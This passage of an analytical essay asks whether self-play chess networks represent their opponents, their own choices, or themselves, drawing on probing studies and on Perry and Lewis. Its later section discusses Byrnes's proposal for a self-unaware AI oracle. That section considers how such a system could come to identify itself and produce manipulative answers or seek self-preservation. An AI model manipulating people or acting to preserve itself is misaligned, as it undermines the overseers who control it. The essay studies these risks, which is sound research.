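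A chess player can see the whole board, so only the opponent's future choices are hidden. In self-play, the same network makes those choices, so in principle it already contains the opponent's general way of playing. This removes one reason to learn an opponent's traits separately, but there is still reason to predict its moves. The landmark agents could also see everything, and their networks still made other agents' targets easier to read.

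**Varied players.** AlphaZero's training opponents have no lasting habits, so at any one time there is practically only one z and almost nothing to gain from identifying it. Self-play resembles training the cook with one partner, except that the chess network also plays the partner's part. Probes did find some information about speed in the cook that had trained with one partner, so a chess network could also hold such information, although the lack of variety makes training less likely to favour it.

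**Memory.** The matching-pennies network needed about 20 rounds to identify its opponent reliably. AlphaZero's input contains only four of the opponent's moves, and its network carries no memory from one turn to the next. Suppose that careful players blunder on 2% of their moves and careless ones on 10%, and that both are equally common. After four moves without a blunder, the chance that the opponent is careless falls only from 50% to 42%. After 40 such moves, it would be 3%. A blunder among the four would raise the chance to 79%, but most four-move histories would not contain one. A network could also find signs of weak play in the position itself, but it would then have to work out which side had made the mistakes.

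**An incentive to adapt.** A chess player can gain by setting a trap that a particular opponent is likely to miss. Matching pennies shows that this incentive can exist in a zero-sum game if the opponent has a weakness. In self-play, though, a trap works only if the network's own search would miss it from the other side. Training then favours the trap against every opponent, and corrects the weakness as the network learns from its losses. AlphaZero gains a lot from knowing the best reply to its move, but it can get that reply from its own policy with the roles exchanged.

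These comparisons make the separate-opponent account less plausible for AlphaZero and Leela, at least for lasting traits such as skill or style. They do little to distinguish the mirror account from the board-only account, since either could be true of a network whose opponents are all copies of itself.

### How far the comparison goes

The Overcooked experiment provides the best evidence on what leads agents to model their partners, but it differs from chess in ways that could matter. The cook and its partner want the same result, and the partner obeys the cook's instructions. Chess players can influence each other, for example by giving check, but cannot give each other instructions. A chess opponent may also have reason to hide its plans, while the partners in Overcooked had fixed skills and did not adapt to the learner.

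The networks also differ in capacity. An agent with a small memory may keep only what helps it earn reward, while a chess network with many more activations could hold facts that it rarely uses. The cooking probes tested for speed, a lasting trait that affects almost every step, whereas a chess opponent's particular weakness may matter only once in a game.

The competitive experiments do not fill these gaps. Matching pennies has no board and no long plans, and Petran and Edelkamp's agent had its opponent model built in. A closer test would train three small AlphaZero-type networks that take a long move history as input. One would learn through ordinary self-play. Another would play opponents that each had a lasting weakness, such as often overlooking knight forks. The third would play opponents that differed only in a harmless habit, such as which of two equally good openings they preferred.

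If the cooking result carries over, probes should identify the weakness in the second network better than the habit in the third, even when both are equally easy to infer from the moves. The researcher should measure how easy each is to infer with a predictor trained only on the move history. The researcher could then test whether the second network uses what it has learned by replacing the activations that identify one opponent with those for another, and checking whether the network sets the trap that suits the substituted opponent.

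## What would either result show about self-knowledge?

A chess network that set traps for a careless opponent would hold information about another player. This would not settle whether it also held information about itself, which depends on what counts as self-knowledge.

A **role label** marks something as belonging to the side to move. Othello-GPT's "mine" is a role label, so it applies to Black's discs on Black's turn and to White's discs on White's turn.

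A network's **model of its own choices** would be information about which moves it tends to pick, including its mistakes. Leela sometimes rejects a winning sacrifice in favour of a quiet move. It could have this tendency without representing it, just as a person can play too cautiously for years without realising it.

**Self-identification** would require the network to represent that the player with these tendencies is itself.

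### The shopper and the two gods

Philosophers usually explain self-identification through cases in which it is missing. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap of the counter, until he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

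No description can replace the word "I" in this explanation. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have led Perry to stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

In a variation, there are mirrors at both ends of the counter. Perry sees his own reflection, takes it for the other shopper, and believes that the man he sees is making a mess. The belief is true and is about Perry himself, but he responds by pushing his cart faster. A self-play network could be in a similar position. It might predict Black's reply accurately, and its own parameters might produce that reply, yet it would use the prediction only to play against Black.

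The comparison is inexact because the man in the mirror is Perry himself, while the opponent in self-play is another run of the same network with the opposite aim. For a chess network, self-identification would include representing the other player as a copy of itself.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. They have no more facts about the world to learn, so Lewis concludes that a belief about oneself ascribes a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

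Similarly, complete information about how two chess players choose their moves would not be enough for a network to identify which player it was. A role label would indicate which pieces to move, but it switches to the other player after every turn.

Some philosophers deny that these cases raise a special problem about the self, and treat them as examples of a more general problem, such as not realising that two names refer to the same person. Perry still defends the original claim in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). The dispute matters little for experiments, because both sides can accept that the shopper acts differently after making the connection.

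### When does a network represent a choice?

Othello-GPT's disc labels met the three criteria for representation that Millière and Buckner take from mainstream theories. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar criteria into tests for language models:

- **Information:** a probe can read the property from the activations on new inputs.
- **Use:** reducing that information, while changing as little else as possible, makes the output worse in the way one would expect.
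- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property, and correcting them improves the output.

Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" with "is" or "are". If an edit reduces the information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. A change from "is" to "was" would suggest that the edit damaged something else.

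A chess network playing White could misrepresent the opponent's choice and mistakenly move its queen to a square where Black's rook can take it. Taking the queen would leave Black's back rank unguarded and allow checkmate. But Black has a better reply, a pawn move that gives the king an escape square and leaves the queen under attack.

The network may not have represented Black's reply. It may have missed that the pawn move gives the king an escape, which is an error about the board. Or it may have represented both replies correctly but expected Black to take the queen. Only this last error misrepresents Black's choice. To test for it, a researcher would change the network's expected reply from the capture to the pawn move, and check that probes for attacked squares and possible checkmates give the same readings as before. If the network had misrepresented Black's choice, this change should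 make the queen move less likely.

It is not always clear which player's choice a prediction should be judged against. In self-play, the correct prediction is the move a copy of the network would make. If the network later faces a beginner who does take the queen, its prediction of the pawn move is wrong for the beginner, though it would be right for the players the network learned from. Harding defines representation relative to a chosen task and notes that theories differ on whether errors caused by a change in circumstances count as misrepresentation. A wrong prediction about an unfamiliar opponent therefore cannot by itself show whether the network was representing that opponent or a copy of itself.

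Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the misrepresentation criterion. For a driver who stays on the highways, a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is as good as a perfect map. Similarly, a network could predict the wrong reply in most quiet positions and still play well if it was right when the reply decided the game. Yetman instead requires the information to help produce behaviour that withstands small changes in conditions, and expects a representation to explain behaviour across a range of tasks. By these standards, a predicted reply should affect both the policy and value heads, even when an irrelevant piece moves.

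*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant, but for beliefs it requires coherence and uniformity as well as accuracy and use. Coherence means that the beliefs fit together, and uniformity means that the network encodes them in the same way across subjects. Self-identification is more like a belief than a role label is, so it would be reasonable to hold it to this higher standard.

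### Does Leela predict its own moves?

A probe for a network's next move should succeed on activations near the output, because the policy head computes the move from them. So the probe's success there is not evidence that the network has a model of its own choices.

Jenner and colleagues' finding that Leela uses its own follow-up move to choose its first move is better evidence of self-knowledge. But the experiments used only puzzles in which Leela finds the follow-up when its turn comes, so they can't distinguish a prediction of its own behaviour from a plan that it carries out.

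A researcher could look for lines in which Leela would later miss the best follow-up. If the activations before the first move represent the best follow-up, the network is computing what it should play. If they represent the weaker move that it will choose, they carry information about how it chooses moves.

### If the network models its opponent separately

If a network predicted that a careless Black would make a mistake that the network would avoid in Black's place, it would represent another player's choices, but it would not have to represent its own. It could have detailed information about its opponent while its own side remained only the point of view from which it picks a move, just as a street map can show every building in a city without marking where its reader is standing.

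Existing designs show that a system can be built to model other players without also being built to model itself. The soccer agent built by He and colleagues has a network that processes its opponent's behaviour but none that describes its own. Maia-2 receives a rating for each player, but the mover's rating describes the person whose move it is predicting, so neither of the two players it distinguishes is Maia-2 itself.

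One could object that modelling some opponents requires modelling oneself. In the matching-pennies experiment, some opponents searched for biases in the network's choices and used them to choose their next move, so predicting that move required information about the network's own habits. The same would be true of a chess player who had prepared against AlphaZero's favourite openings.

This argument is convincing for opponents that adapt, but a network needs no information about itself to predict that a player will overlook knight forks. Even against an opponent that adapts, a record of recent moves may be enough for the prediction. The matching-pennies network received its own last choice as input, so it could follow the pattern of its choices without representing how it made them.

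### If the network mirrors itself

The mirror account resembles simulation theory, a philosophical account of how people understand each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains, simulation theory holds that people predict how someone will solve a problem by solving it themselves, with adjustments for differences such as skill. The rival view is that people apply a theory of how minds work.

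Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that simulation does not require people to examine their own mental states. A system that has to predict similar systems can use its own planning process as a stand-in for theirs, without needing a theory of how that process works. Gordon also argues that people treat facts as shared by default. To understand why a woman steps aside on a path, an observer needs to represent the puddle in front of her, but not who knows about it. The observer separates the woman's view of the facts from their own only when there is a reason to, such as a failed prediction.

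Self-play puts little pressure on a network to represent the opponent separately from itself. Both players have the same parameters and the same view of the board. The opponent searches before it moves, so it is stronger than the network alone, but training corrects for this by improving the policy for both sides at once. The players have opposite aims, but a role label can account for that. If Gordon's account applies to chess networks, a mirror could work with role labels alone.

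Alvin Goldman, another simulation theorist, disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman holds that a simulator must recognise its own mental states, which generally requires concepts of those states and an introspective basis for applying them. By that standard, evidence that a network uses the same machinery for itself and its opponent would show only part of what simulation requires.

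One could argue that predicting a copy well already amounts to having a model of oneself. Black's reply comes from the same parameters, so accurate information about it is also information about what the network would do in Black's place. If the network uses this information and can be wrong about it, it meets Harding's criteria, even if nothing labels the information as being about the network itself. KataGo's prediction of the reply is a clear example of such information.

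The reply makes a good case that a mirror could contain a model of its own choices. However, the network might be predicting the best move rather than the move it would choose itself. A strong player usually chooses the best move, so an accurate prediction fits either explanation. Positions where the network chooses badly could distinguish the two. Suppose it predicts that Black will play a quiet move, which it would also wrongly choose as Black, while its activations indicate that a sacrifice would be better for Black. It would then be representing the predicted move as a mistake, which makes sense only if it is predicting a player's choice.

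Even this would not show self-identification. Perry has accurate information about the man in the mirror, who is Perry himself, but he could predict the man's every turn and still chase him without realizing that he is the man.

### If the probes find nothing

A failed test would not show that the network lacks the information, because linear probes can miss information encoded nonlinearly and edits can leave usable copies behind. To reduce the risk of missed copies, Harding suggests training several probes for each property and checking an edit against all of them.

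For self-identification there is a more basic difficulty. Harding and Yetman both measure information by

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Let X be whether the opponent is a copy of the network, and let Y be the network's activations. In self-play the opponent is always a copy, so H(X) is zero and the information is zero too. These games give a probe nothing to distinguish, and gave the network no reason to encode a fact that never changed.

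The complete system can still depend on that fact. AlphaZero's search calls the same network for both players, so the assumption that Black chooses moves as White does is part of the program. If engineers made the search call Maia-2 on Black's turns, the system would treat its opponent as a human player. The network choosing White's moves would be unchanged, so a probe on it could not detect the difference.

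But if a researcher always explains failure this way, no result can count against their claim. If the same methods find the expected reply in KataGo but repeatedly miss it in Leela, the more likely explanation is that Leela represents it weakly or not at all. Pointing to the search also changes the question from what the network learned to what its programmers assumed.

### What self-identification would change

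Perry's analysis suggests a behavioural test. Well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" will all check their own carts, although each has a belief about a different person. They act alike because they share what Perry calls a belief state.

An experiment could give an agent game records and reports of weaknesses for several groups of players, one of which consists of copies of the agent. If the copies are reported to overlook knight forks often, an agent that models this group should try more forks against it. An agent that identifies itself as a member of the group should also check more carefully whether its own moves allow forks, even when playing against others. To find out that it belongs to the group, it would have to compare the recorded moves with those it would choose.

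No report should have mentioned the weakness during training. Otherwise, the agent could have learned to guard against forks whenever a report mentioned them. AlphaZero and Leela have no input for such reports, so the test would need a different agent.

Even if success showed only that the agent connects two kinds of information, as a sceptic might say, that connection would have the same effect as Perry's discovery in the supermarket, provided it also worked for new weaknesses. It would turn a fact about some player into a reason for the agent to change its own behaviour.

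### An AI designed without a model of itself

These distinctions matter for a 2019 AI safety proposal by the researcher Steven Byrnes, who suggested building powerful AI systems that have no concept of themselves. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to predict data about the world, such as everything on the internet. In its model of the world, the system, its parts and its effects would have no special status. People could then ask the model for, say, the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years, and test the treatment themselves. Byrnes argued that such a system would not try to manipulate people or preserve itself, because it would not represent that it exists.

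The system might learn from the news that an AI project was using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it was itself that project. Byrnes reasoned that a first-person perspective cannot follow from any amount of third-person information.

Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, which Lewis discusses, supports this up to a point. Lingens has amnesia and is lost in Stanford's library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but these alone cannot tell him who or where he is. Lewis adds that Lingens can still work it out, because he also perceives his surroundings. If the books convince him that Lingens is the only person in the situation he perceives, he can conclude that he is Lingens.

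A self-unaware system would therefore need to have no information about its own situation that it could match with a description. Byrnes hoped to keep information about the world separate from information about the system's own operation, and to verify formally that the two never mix.

Readers objected that this might not be possible. One pointed out that a system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so systems like those in Byrnes's examples could well develop models of themselves. Byrnes accepted that some of the examples were wrong. Later in 2019 he replaced the proposal with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and he has since added a note saying he is no longer excited about this direction.

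Another reader argued that the danger comes from agency, meaning that a system chooses actions based on their predicted consequences. Storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" in a system's memory would not make it an agent, and a system could be an agent without it. A comment on *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* makes the related point that an AI that can explain how to cure Alzheimer's disease must be searching for a cure in some way, even if nobody programmed an explicit search.

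### Would self-play undermine the design?

Byrnes considered the design incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, because such a system has a special concept of its own actions. AlphaZero learns this way, and its input labels which pieces are its own. But Byrnes also wrote that a chess program gives little cause for concern, since it plans only within the game and has no model of the computer it runs on. The design therefore need not exclude role labels that apply only to a game.

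The design lets the system model its own choices, as long as it models itself as it would anything else. It might read about its earlier answers in the newspapers, or even read its own source code. Byrnes acknowledged that when people ask for a cure for Alzheimer's, the system might predict that scientists will get one from the AI in Mexico. Its answer would then depend on how it expects that AI to behave, and if it wrongly expected manipulation, it could produce a manipulative answer. Byrnes thought this error very unlikely, but suggested asking only about discoveries by groups without access to such an AI.

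Self-play could make this kind of model more detailed, because predicting the other player means predicting a copy. One reader suggested that a system would be self-unaware if no feedback loop carried information about it back to its input. Self-play has such a loop, because each new position depends partly on the network's own earlier moves. In chess, this feedback contains nothing about computers or people. A system that negotiated with its copies in ordinary language and also read the news could more easily make Lingens's inference.

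The design has to exclude self-identification, but given the objection about agency, that may not be enough. By that reader's definition, an agent's model of the world treats its own action as undecided, so the agent can compare the consequences of each option. AlphaZero does this for moves on the board and needs only a role label to track which moves are its own. A similar label in a model of the real world could let a system plan around its own actions, even if it had no model of how it chooses and did not identify itself with any AI described in its data.

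The design would therefore have to exclude both role labels for real-world actions and self-identification. Self-play seems most likely to strengthen the system's model of its own choices, which would be dangerous mainly when combined with one of those two.

### What each result would support

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probes read "mine" and "yours", and editing these labels changes the moves | Role labels | Whether the network represents either player's choices |
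| Before its first move, the network represents a later mistake of its own | A model of its own choices | Whether it represents that player as itself |
| The expected reply matches the network's own policy, including its mistakes | The mirror account, and possibly a model of its own choices | Whether the prediction is about a player or the best move, and whether the network represents the opponent as a copy |
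| The expected reply changes with the opponent's past play in a way the network's own policy does not | The separate-opponent account | Whether the network represents anything about its own way of choosing |
| Probes and edits find the reply in KataGo but not in the network under test | Some evidence that this network does not represent the reply | Nonlinear codes, and assumptions built into the search |
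| In mixed training, a probe distinguishes copies from other opponents | Information about the type of opponent | Whether the network represents itself as one of that type |
| A new report about copies makes the agent guard against the same weakness in its own play | Self-identification, judged by its effect on behaviour | Whether this carries over to other tasks and fits with the agent's other beliefs |
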